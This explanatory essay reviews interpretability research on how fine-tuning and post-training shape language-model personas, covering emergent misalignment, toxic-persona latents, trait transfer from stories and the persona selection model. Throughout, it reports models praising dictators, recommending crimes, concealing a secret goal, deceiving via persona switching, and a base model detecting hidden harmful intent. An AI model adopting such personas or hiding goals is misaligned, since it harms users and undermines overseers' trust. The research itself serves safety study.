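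Yu and colleagues tested whether these changes matter by adding them to the activations of a student that had skipped the warm-up and subtracting them from those of one that had done it. As a control, they applied changes of the same sizes to the wrong latents. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, in per cent.

| Student | Unaltered | With the warm-up's changes added or removed | With shuffled changes |
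|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up | 18.6 | 21.3 (added) | 15.9 |
| Warm-up | 21.9 | 19.2 (removed) | 23.4 |

Adding the changes gave most of the benefit of the warm-up without training, and removing them took most of it away. The differences are small, at 2.7 points in each direction, but their 95% intervals exclude zero. The shuffled control shows that the effect depends on which latents change.

Yu and colleagues suggest that differences in the data explain why supervised fine-tuning created latents in one study and not in the other. Their warm-up used solutions from the same teacher that the student would later learn from, on the same questions, whereas Shi and colleagues used solutions from a separate, stronger model. The crosscoders may also have caused the difference, since Shi and colleagues used the L1 penalty, which tends to produce spurious exclusive latents, and Yu and colleagues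 used BatchTopK, which favours shared ones. Training a BatchTopK crosscoder on the models of Shi and colleagues would help decide between these explanations.

Finding no new latents is also weaker evidence when two models are nearly identical, because small changes can go unnoticed. The Delta-Crosscoder is meant to solve this problem. In the three main experiments, the student's activations before and after training differed by only 7% to 12% of their length.

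### One latent for tool use

What training added is easier to distinguish from what the model already had when a skill depends on an exact format. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools. They used dedicated-feature crosscoders, which reserve some latents for each model. Strengthening one of the latents reserved for the trained model raised its rate of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points. The best result with an ordinary crosscoder was a gain of 70 points, which took 33 latents.

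The single latent responds to the markers and boilerplate around a tool call, not to the general idea of using a tool. The team found a similar split between format and tool choice when they passed the base model's activations through the crosscoders without steering. The base model had never named a suitable tool before, and now did so on 6.8% of prompts on average, but it never produced the required format with any of the 48 crosscoders. The choice of tool seems to draw partly on representations that both models share, while the format is specific to the trained model.

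Three caveats apply to the 65 points. First, they come from the best setting on only 40 prompts, and Shportko and colleagues have not repeated the test on new ones. Second, just passing the trained model's activations through a crosscoder raised the score from 19% to about 50% on average. Third, a call counts as "correct" if it names a tool listed in the prompt. In a published example, the unsteered model said the request was unclear and asked for details. The steered model made up a request to split a list into chunks, then called the tool for splitting lists. The scoring counts this as a success, although many users would rather be asked for details.

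The team measured how readily the model makes tool calls under one fixed prompt. They did not look for a prompt that would bring out the base model's best performance, so they don't claim that reinforcement learning gave the model an ability it lacked.

### Comparing preference algorithms

Preference training is more closely related to persona, because the judgements it learns from are often about how an assistant should answer. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six preference algorithms to each of three small models. All three were already instruction-tuned, so the study shows what further preference training does to a chat model, not how a base model becomes one.

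The team first trained probes to tell preferred responses from rejected ones using the difference between their activations. The probes did better after KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and after GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. PPO, the classic reinforcement learning method, and SimPO, a variant of DPO, made little difference. The probes did worse in the Llama and Qwen models after DPO and after ORPO, which combines a preference term with supervised fine-tuning.

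Crosscoder comparisons suggest that the last two results have different causes. Most latents remained shared under every algorithm, but DPO rotated many of them, so their directions in the two models no longer matched, while ORPO mostly weakened them. ORPO also lowered the Llama model's average score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12, so the model's internal changes may reflect a failed training run more than the algorithm itself. DPO slightly raised the same model's score, to 6.45, which shows that preferences can become harder to read from a model's activations without its answers getting worse.

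The results varied between model families. Sinha and colleagues describe them as diagnostic because they did not intervene on the latents to test whether the changes affect behaviour. Still, persona vectors from OLMo-3's base model lost some of their effect at the DPO stage, and this may have happened because the chat model's own trait directions had turned away from them. The rotation under DPO lends some support to this explanation. Extracting the same persona vectors just before and after DPO and measuring the angle between them would show whether the directions had turned.

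## Fine-tuning that changes the model's persona

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning chat models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. Training on secure code did not cause the effect, and it largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

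The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley's team found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a broader set of 48.

The six thousand pieces of faulty code used for fine-tuning contain nothing about dictators, so whatever the model now writes about them must draw on something it learned earlier. If pretraining had already taught it how malicious people talk, fine-tuning would only need to activate such a character, which is much more plausible than building one from so little data. Emergent misalignment is therefore a useful test of whether training can select a persona. It can't show how the Assistant came about, because ordinary post-training uses far more data.

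Selection is also not the only possible explanation. In what Nadaf calls the inference account, the model treats bad examples as evidence about who is writing and changes its representation of the author, which affects every subject. In the accumulation account, some of the weight changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too, without involving a character.

### The toxic persona latent

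In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write questions in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers from any one domain caused broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

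The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to fine-tuning that "erodes safety alignment". Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on bad advice misaligned it about as much as it did the ordinary version. The loss of trained refusals therefore can't be the whole explanation, though this version had still been trained to be helpful and could have lost the effects of other parts of its post-training.

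Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also caused emergent misalignment when they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, so they suggest that the training may have drawn on a representation the model already had. In its written reasoning, the trained model sometimes referred to other characters, such as a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT".

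The team looked for such representations by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the base version of GPT-4o. They applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose on 44 test prompts. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

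Latent 10, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, was the most effective. In web text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, including an exchange in which two German airmen joke about firing on mansions. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. When a prompt offered the model one wish, its answer was unlimited control over the lives of all people. Steering the misaligned models away from the latent suppressed their misalignment. In both directions, the team used the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers to at most 10%.

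The rise in this latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. It also gave an early warning, rising substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. Persona vectors can similarly track personality shifts during fine-tuning.

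Another experiment suggests why training would activate the latent. Adding it to the original model, without changing any weights, made the model better at predicting the answers in every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting those in almost every good-advice dataset. Activating a toxic character is therefore a direct way to reduce the training loss on bad advice. Doing so also activates the character's other habits, which would explain why the misalignment spreads.

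The misalignment was easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on secure code, a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time, and 35 steps on correct health advice brought the rate down to 0.5%. One would expect this if the Assistant persona was still available and training only had to reactivate it. But a short round of training might undo the effects of another short round, whatever those effects were.

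The method is biased towards finding that fine-tuning selects existing concepts rather than creating new ones. Because the autoencoder was trained only on the base model, it could describe the effects of fine-tuning only using concepts the base model already represented. Anything new would have ended up in its reconstruction error. The steering results show that latents learned from the base model can cause and suppress misalignment, but they don't rule out that fine-tuning also created something new.

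The misaligned models also don't match any single character. Different training sets activated different mixtures of the ten latents, and no model's pattern of bad behaviour matched that of any one latent. Several of the latents represent sarcasm, including one for long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm latent could cause factual errors.

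### The same search in four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search in four open-weight chat models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and a separate copy on good answers in the same field. Comparing the two versions cancels out changes that come only from training on the field. Fine-tuning on the harmful answers produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%.

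Most of the latents that changed were not obviously related to misalignment. Among those that were, latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in all four models, while latents for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. The team chose 25 to 39 promising latents per model and steered the model with each one, again allowing at most 10% incoherent answers.

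| Model | Latents tested | Latents that caused misalignment | Strongest latent | Misalignment from steering | Highest rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

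The last column uses the results for each field. The paper's own summary gives lower maximums for Llama (22.9%) and Qwen (24.6%).

In Gemma 3, steering with one latent caused much more misalignment than any of the fine-tuning. The latent is active when users try to put an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode, and steering with it made the model call itself a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans. As a control, the team steered each model with 50 latents chosen at random from the 200 that fine-tuning had strengthened most. In the three models with reported averages, the random latents reached a highest misalignment rate of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones. The effect of steering therefore depends on which of the strengthened latents is used.

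Steering could also reverse most of the models' misalignment. After medical training, strengthening a Llama latent for claims about being an assistant reduced misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%, and strengthening a Gemma 2 latent for polite uncertainty reduced it from 27.5% to 1.3%. The Llama result fits the idea that fine-tuning had moved the model away from the Assistant persona and steering moved it back. The Gemma result has a simpler explanation, since politeness and hedging would make most answers less harmful whatever the persona.

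### Tracing the latents to web pages

Vetter and colleagues then looked for the kind of text that might have taught the models these latents. The models' pretraining data isn't public, so they took one million web documents from Dolma 3, an open pretraining collection, spread equally over 24 topics. They ran the documents through the models and, for each of 23 latents that could cause misalignment, ranked the documents by the latent's average activation.

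Some latents were most active on descriptions of villains and manipulators, often from fan sites. Others responded to writing about domination and coercive control, including first-person accounts of abuse. The latents for sarcasm and for getting around restrictions responded to style more than subject, and their top documents covered many topics. Blogs and opinion posts were common throughout.

A document can activate a latent without having helped create it. As a partial test, the team fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 documents that most activated one of its latents. The latent's activation rose in 21 of 23 cases, but training on raw web text also made the models write like web pages instead of answering questions. So for three of the latents, the researchers turned the best documents into question-and-answer pairs, keeping as much of the human wording as possible. The highest misalignment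 rate was 4.6%, in a run where 32% of the answers were incoherent.

The results changed when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers using the same documents only as inspiration. Gemma 3 trained on these examples reached 10.4% misalignment, with fewer than 10% of its answers incoherent. Examples based on a Gemma 3 latent also raised Gemma 2 to 10.8% misalignment. Examples based on random documents produced only 4.0% in Gemma 3 under the same training settings, so the content of the documents mattered as well as the format.

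Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant role rather than create a new one. Synthetic examples would then work well because they show an assistant behaving like the villain, which a web page about the villain doesn't. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the synthetic examples differed from the human text in wording as well as format. Adding or removing such documents during pretraining would test more directly where the latents come from.

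### A character or just harmful content?

A general direction for harmful content could explain many of these results without assuming that the model adopts a character. Wang and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who subtracted a model's mean activation on aligned answers from its mean on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it improved many different misaligned models. But misaligned answers contain more harmful material and also sound as if a worse person wrote them, so the vector could represent either harmful content or a character.

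Wang and colleagues used jailbreaks to try to separate the effects of character and harm on the toxic persona latent. Some jailbreaks give the model a transgressive character to play, while others use a different pretext, such as historical research. In 93% of pairs with one jailbreak of each kind, the latent was more active on the one with a character. Since both kinds seek forbidden answers, this suggests that the latent responds to characters and not only to harm. The evidence isn't conclusive, because prompts that describe an evil character may also contain more offensive language.

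Nadaf kept the content constant by running Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Any difference in the activations therefore came from the system prompt. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas and reduced the differences in each to a subspace of four directions. The four subspaces overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would. About 82% of what they shared lay outside a comparable subspace for writing style.

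Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad examples while removing the subspace from its activations at every step. This intervention reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding increasing amounts of the subspace to the original model raised misalignment from 0% to 45.4%, and a random vector had no such effect. The subspace also overlaps with the direction for the Assistant, but the intervention worked equally well after Nadaf removed the overlap.

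This is the best evidence that the model's representation of the speaker matters, but it has a serious weakness, which is that removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data. The intervention may have prevented the model from representing any reckless speaker, in which case there was no misalignment to spread. The subspace might also represent the idea of recklessness, carried over from the system prompt, rather than a reckless person. And since Nadaf extracted it from a chat model, it could have come from either pretraining or post-training.

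The inference account also predicts that insecure code will cause more misalignment than the same code in an educational setting. Nadaf found a small difference of this kind in the first step of training, but not in the finished models. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to tell characters apart. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing each of 100 roles, such as a Himalayan tour guide. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its general knowledge showed no statistically detectable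 decline.

The fine-tuned models didn't resemble the toxic characters Costa and Vicente tested, either. The original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when playing those characters, whereas most models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, rated nearly all the moral values highly. In Qwen3-235B, activations for different characters also varied along fewer dimensions after insecure-code training, most clearly in the final layers. Fine-tuning in general causes some of the damage, since training on secure code also made answers less repeatable. Costa and Vicente accept that a model could both shift towards a darker persona and lose some of its ability to represent personas.

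A model with a coherent misaligned persona might also be expected to identify as misaligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of bad data. Some of the models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but identified as aligned AI systems. The second pattern could mean that the harmful behaviour had separated from the model's self-concept, or that the new persona lies. Self-descriptions alone can't show which explanation is correct.

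### Traits learned from stories

Emergent misalignment experiments usually fine-tune a model on examples of the Assistant giving bad answers. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether the Assistant would also pick up traits from other people. The researchers fine-tuned chat models on short third-person stories with only human characters, then tested the models in ordinary conversations.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about someone giving advice. In 100 of them, the person asking for help becomes insulting and the helper responds with friendly but subtly harmful advice. After training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude, and never when the user stayed polite. When the training stories were all harmless, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

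The Assistant also acquired preferences that no character had stated. Kimi-K2.6, another chat model, was trained on stories in which helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language showed that they liked or disliked the work. The model then chose a spreadsheet task over emotional support 66% of the time if the helpers had liked the work, 16% if they had disliked it, and 43% if the stories were neutral. Its preference for logic puzzles over finding comforting films or books shifted in the same direction, although neither activity appeared in the stories.

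To find out which characters influence the Assistant most, the researchers gave different characters different quirks. A helpful character might start talking about bees when told not to do something, while a dismissive one would talk about crows. The Assistant adopted the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The researchers also swapped the animals between characters, which ruled out the possibility that bees were easier to learn. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, the dismissive character's quirk became more common than the helpful one's, so the model had learned both quirks and linked each to a kind of person.

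Using the same method, the researchers wrote stories with a blank for the university on a helper's mug or sweatshirt, then filled in either an elite university or a less prestigious one. The Assistant adopted the quirks of elite-university helpers 49.6% of the time and those of the others 21.7% of the time. It may represent itself as more like a graduate of an elite university such as Yale, perhaps because both seem knowledgeable, or it may give more weight to prestigious sources. *Story Imprinting* argues against the second explanation by citing earlier work in which a source's credibility had little effect on what models came to believe.

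Copying patterns of words can't easily explain these results. The insults and harmful advice varied from story to story, and the spreadsheet preference carried over from descriptions of body language to explicit choices. The results also depended on how much the speaker resembled the Assistant, which wouldn't matter if the model had only learned a word-level habit.

*Story Imprinting* argues that its findings complicate the persona selection model. A story about somebody else isn't direct evidence about the Assistant's character, as a bad answer from the Assistant would be. Pretraining is also unlikely to have supplied a character who talks about bees when told not to do something. The model could already represent helpful people and bees, but fine-tuning must have linked them, which is closer to combining old representations than to selecting a complete persona. However, the quirk reached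 the Assistant because the model already treated the Assistant as similar to helpful humans, which fits the view that the Assistant draws on characters from pretraining.

In most of the experiments, the stories were written in the Assistant's turn, so training may have associated the Assistant with the characters' behaviour more directly than if it had only read about them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, which they trained on the stories without a chat format. The transfer was much weaker when they mixed the stories with text resembling pretraining data.

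## The argument that post-training selects a persona

In emergent misalignment, training on a few thousand bad examples seems to activate characters that a model learned from its pretraining text. The persona selection model extends this idea to post-training as a whole. Marks and colleagues, who published it in February 2026, start with what a model needs in order to predict the next token well. In one example, Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a base model has to track what each of them knows and wants. It learns many characters by predicting huge numbers of such texts, and post-training then elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant.

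Marks and colleagues don't claim that this idea is new. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators that can run many characters, and Andreas argued that they model the beliefs and goals of whoever produced a text. In 2023 Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as role-playing. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed the same year, is more about abilities than characters. It holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and skill in pretraining, and that post-training mostly teaches it which style and format to use.

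The newer model treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If c is a candidate character, x a prompt and y the response that training rewards, then

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c).

Training on a prompt x with response y makes characters who would have answered x with y more probable, and other characters less probable. Post-training never narrows the candidates to exactly one, so a prompt can shift the probabilities again. Marks and colleagues use this to explain why a prompt full of examples in which the Assistant obeys harmful requests can jailbreak a model: the examples are strong evidence that this particular Assistant obeys such requests.

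One can set out the case for selection as four premises:

1. A base model represents many characters and traits.
2. Post-training leaves those representations in place.
3. The Assistant's behaviour depends on them.
4. Little else drives its behaviour.

If all four premises are true, post-training mainly selects a persona. Marks and colleagues don't put their argument in this form, and they leave the fourth premise open. Without that premise, post-training could keep every old character and still add a great deal.

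### What the base model already has

The first premise has good support. Researchers have extracted working trait vectors from OLMo-3 after 0.22% of its pretraining, and Gemma's base model separates a bard's answers from a consultant's along much the same directions as its chat model. Keeman claims "direct empirical support" for the persona selection model because emotion probes did about as well in base models as in chat models, but that result concerns how models read emotion rather than how they play a character.

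The Assistant knows some things that can't have come from pretraining, such as the syntax that Anthropic's models use to call tools, which no character in web text knows. Marks and colleagues reply that the model learns a new fact about the Assistant, namely that it knows this syntax. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since any new skill can be described as a fact about the Assistant. The claim that the Assistant's character comes from pretraining could still be refuted, and Marks and colleagues see gaps there too. Few stories feature someone who is comfortable with being switched off or who works alongside many copies of themselves, so they recommend writing such characters and adding them to the pretraining data. A developer who does this has still built part of the Assistant's character, but through pretraining instead of post-training.

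A related objection is that combining old traits in a new way may count as building a persona rather than selecting one. If a base model can represent 20 traits at three levels each, there are about 3.5 billion possible combinations, and authors have written almost none of them. Picking one of these combinations takes about 32 yes-or-no choices, compared with about eight for picking one of the 275 roles in the Assistant Axis study. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found trait directions that appear early and last, and it takes them as evidence that post-training elicits personas rather than installing them. But even if every trait is old, post-training could still have assembled the Assistant from them.

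The disagreement is substantive because the two descriptions predict different side effects. If training selects a ready-made character, the model should also gain traits that nobody trained. Marks and colleagues cite a model that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds. It began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. If training assembled characters trait by trait, it should have changed the bird names without affecting the number of states. Narrow fine-tuning therefore looks like selection, but ordinary post-training covers far more situations and lasts far longer, so it has many more chances to separate traits that usually go together.

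### What post-training leaves in place

To support the second premise, Marks and colleagues cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders trained on a base model also worked on its chat version, and Minder and colleagues' finding that only a small share of latents are chat-only. But Marks and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect. If reused representations are easier to interpret than new ones, researchers will overestimate how much reuse there is.

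Even if post-training leaves a persona representation in place, it may change how strongly that representation affects the model's answers. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) examined how personas with 57 different attributes affect answers before and after training. Training could increase the overall effect of personas and still weaken the effect of one attribute. The evidence was strongest in OLMo-3, where the result held with chat interfaces, with the order of the answers reversed and with an independently written set of questions. If post-training only adjusts the strength of personas, as the pretraining study concludes, it must be able to adjust each trait separately.

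Sinha and colleagues found that preference training with DPO can also rotate latents. The premise is still plausible if it means that most of the old directions remain usable, but too strong if it means that they keep the same strength and relations to one another.

### Present but unused

Marks and colleagues give several examples of latents that serve both the Assistant and characters in text. A latent for inner conflict is active when Claude 3 Sonnet faces an ethical dilemma and on stories about people who face one. A latent for holding back one's true thoughts is active when Claude Opus 4.5 fails to reveal something it knows. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a latent for panic responds to a threat of shutdown and to descriptions of panicking people. Steering is stronger evidence than shared activity. Templeton and colleagues made Claude 3 Sonnet sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic by adding latents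 that are active on text about people with those traits.

A model can nonetheless have a persona direction, even a steerable one, that doesn't affect what it ordinarily does. *ANIMASK* (2026) found a similar problem in how models behave in role play. It had six models play characters in simulated stories and compared each decision with the one the same model made without the persona. The comparison covered 2,824 decisions by characters that had passed a test of whether they represented their persona. The persona called for a different choice from the model's default only about a quarter of the time, and it changed the decision in 7% of cases with Gemini and 18% with DeepSeek. One character, Isolde Varne, places her own supremacy above any moral restraint, but when her persona called for force she switched to a more cautious choice, as did the model without the persona.

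An accurate self-description in an interview therefore doesn't show that a persona controls the model's behavior. The study didn't look at activations, and its personas came from prompts, which affect a model less strongly than training does. A defender of the persona selection model could even welcome the result, since the default character evidently strongly influences the model. Still, a persona's presence in a model isn't enough to infer that the model uses it.

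The most direct evidence for the third premise comes from changing the pretraining data. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who increased the number of pretraining texts describing AI systems that behave well or badly. Even after post-training, the assistants behaved correspondingly better or worse. The experiment doesn't show which internal directions carry this effect of the pretraining text.

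Marks and colleagues also cite a case in which they began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence saying that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded that goal, so the content almost certainly came from pretraining. However, the opening strongly suggested a villainous character, so the model's answer is weak evidence about what guides it in ordinary use.

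### How much the Assistant explains

Even perfect evidence for the first three premises wouldn't establish the fourth. An experiment that steers a model with a persona direction shows that the direction can affect behaviour, but doesn't rule out other influences. Marks and colleagues concede this when they ask how "exhaustive" their model is, meaning whether the system's behaviour would ever surprise someone who fully understood the Assistant's traits, beliefs and goals.

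They describe a range of possible answers. At one end is the shoggoth, a tentacled monster that wears the Assistant as a mask. In this picture the network has its own alien goals and could stop acting as the Assistant. At the other end the network is like an operating system or a simulation engine, and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the characters it runs. In between is a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which character to run. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to estimate when a user is getting bored and then switch personalities. The system would pursue engagement even though none of its characters wanted it.

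A router could also make a model deceptive even if none of its personas lie. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it might switch to Bob, who doesn't know what happened. A search for a direction that represents lying could detect the dishonest Alice but miss the switch to Bob.

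They give two reasons to expect that characters explain most behaviour. Post-training may teach little that is fundamentally new, and reusing characters is an easy way to fit the post-training data, because nearly all the examples are conversations that a helpful, knowledgeable person might have had. The evidence on the first reason is mixed. They cite Guo and colleagues, who found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, but also Donoway and colleagues, whose small models seemed to learn hard chess puzzles from scratch. Goal-directed behaviour can certainly arise without characters, since networks that started from random weights and saw no human games have learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level.

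Observations of finished models are mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without any chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were a programming notebook's metadata, much as a base model might. A shoggoth with steady goals would presumably pursue them even without chat formatting. However, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a list of instructions for making anthrax to continue outside a conversation, it always changed the subject. Like the coin-flip result, this shows the Assistant's preferences affecting text that isn't in the Assistant's voice. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, but they acknowledge that the other pictures can also explain this behavior. They don't think these observations settle much, so the fourth premise remains the least supported.

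### Longer reinforcement learning

The fourth premise could also become less true over time. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), accepts the persona selection model for present systems but argues that it will fail later. Pretraining text contains no real superintelligence, so a model that becomes one through reinforcement learning must extrapolate from the characters in that text. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't produce the values humans would reach by growing wiser, because being rewarded for solving programming and mathematics problems is nothing like the way people develop.

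The essay also questions how much of a model's reasoning involves a persona. A reasoning model may propose several answers, compare them and choose the best. The essay gives the example of a robot trying to make coffee while a baby is in its way. A kind persona affects which plans the robot proposes and rejects, but the machinery that generates and compares plans has no character. Reinforcement learning improves that machinery directly.

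One reply in the discussion below the essay was that humans have no superintelligent role models either, so any route to greater intelligence faces the same difficulty. Another was that nothing special happens at the threshold of superintelligence. On this view, the motives that post-training had strengthened would mostly persist, and the danger would come from a persona that had been hiding resentment all along. These replies make a sudden change less likely but don't rule out a gradual one.

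*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that supervised fine-tuning fits the idea that post-training selects a persona more easily than reinforcement learning does. Suppose a model can write like rude Larry or like helpful Bob and Alice. Training it on examples of helpful answers shifts it towards Bob and Alice without erasing Larry, whereas a reward for correct results gives it no example to imitate. But the measurements so far suggest the opposite. Shi and colleagues found many more new latents after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning, and Venhoff and colleagues' steering results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes when a model uses existing mechanisms.

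Those experiments used fairly short training runs, which may be a poor guide to longer ones. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does at least occasionally, but each round changes what the model occasionally does. If the base model would produce a behaviour once in a billion attempts, earlier rounds might raise that to once in a thousand, and later rounds could then make it common. Long training could therefore produce a character that no author ever wrote, even though each step would look like selection.

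Marks and colleagues allow for this by comparing post-training to evolution, which turned the forelimbs of a common ancestor into bat wings and whale flippers. The wing and flipper share the same basic bones, but knowing the ancestor wouldn't explain how a bat flies. Similarly, a heavily trained Assistant might descend from human characters without being explained by them. Marks and colleagues report no sense that their account became a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, though they did not measure this.

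### Explained after the fact

One commenter on the post objected that its argument could have explained the opposite results equally well. If training on insecure code had not made models malicious, the post could have said that the model correctly inferred a careless Assistant rather than an evil one, because most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better. The commenter wanted surprising predictions made in advance.

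One author replied that the training data don't look like ordinary carelessness. The commenter disagreed, since poorly trained developers write insecure code every day. A command that lets every user of a computer read, change and run a file seemed less justifiable to the commenter, who added that people do sometimes use it to get rid of error messages. The author then estimated that about a sixth of the training examples include this command when no one asked for it. In each example, the model fills in a few missing lines of a program and introduces a vulnerability.

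The formula for updating on an example helps show where each of them is right. Suppose the Assistant is initially careful with probability 90%, careless with 9% and malicious with 1%, and that these characters would insert the vulnerability 0.1%, 10% and 50% of the time. After one example, the probabilities are about 6%, 60% and 34%. Carelessness is still the best guess, as the commenter expected, but malice is now far more likely. The author replied that the rise over the original model is what matters. Malice becomes more probable whenever malicious characters are more likely than the average character to write such code, so a complete absence of emergent misalignment would have been hard for the theory to explain.

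Taken literally, the formula overpredicts the size of the effect. After ten such examples, malice would be more than a million times as likely as carelessness, and the actual training set had 6,000. The formula therefore predicts a thoroughly malicious model, but even the affected GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 20% of a selected set of questions. Adding another candidate, such as an Assistant who sabotages code but is otherwise pleasant, can fix the prediction. But with enough freedom to add candidates, the theory could fit almost any rate of misaligned answers.

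The commenter found the archaic bird names harder to explain away. Admitting this was a stretch, the commenter suggested that some modern subculture might enjoy old bird names and that, because the internet is so large, its members might outnumber the 19th-century writers whose work survives. The author added that emergent misalignment had helped persuade him and others of the persona view in the first place, so they hadn't gone looking for evidence to fit a finished theory. That answers a charge of cherry-picking, but it isn't the advance prediction the commenter had asked for.

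A test from October 2026 comes closer to one. If post-training selects a character that the base model has already learned, the base model should be able to recognise that character's writing. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) used a hidden system prompt to tell the chat version of OLMo 3 7B that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to do so here, and should therefore act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. Amram removed every answer that showed visible signs of the prompt.

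The base model then read each answer x to a question q twice, once after a header describing a secretly harmful assistant (A) and once after a neutral header (B). The score is

Λ = log P(x | A, q) − log P(x | B, q).

A score of 0.7 means the answer is about twice as probable under the first header. A single answer is weak evidence, so Amram added up the scores of 30 answers. In the results below, 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

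| Answers compared | Base model | GPT-4.1, asked directly | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret harm against no hidden prompt | 0.94 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Secret harm against secret friendship | 0.88 | 0.64 | 1 |

When asked which prompt had produced its own answers, the OLMo chat model scored only 0.36 on the first comparison. The base version of Qwen2.5, from a different developer, scored 0.82 on the same answers. The signal therefore can't consist only of quirks that OLMo's two versions share, and Amram suggests it may come from pretraining text that most models have in common.

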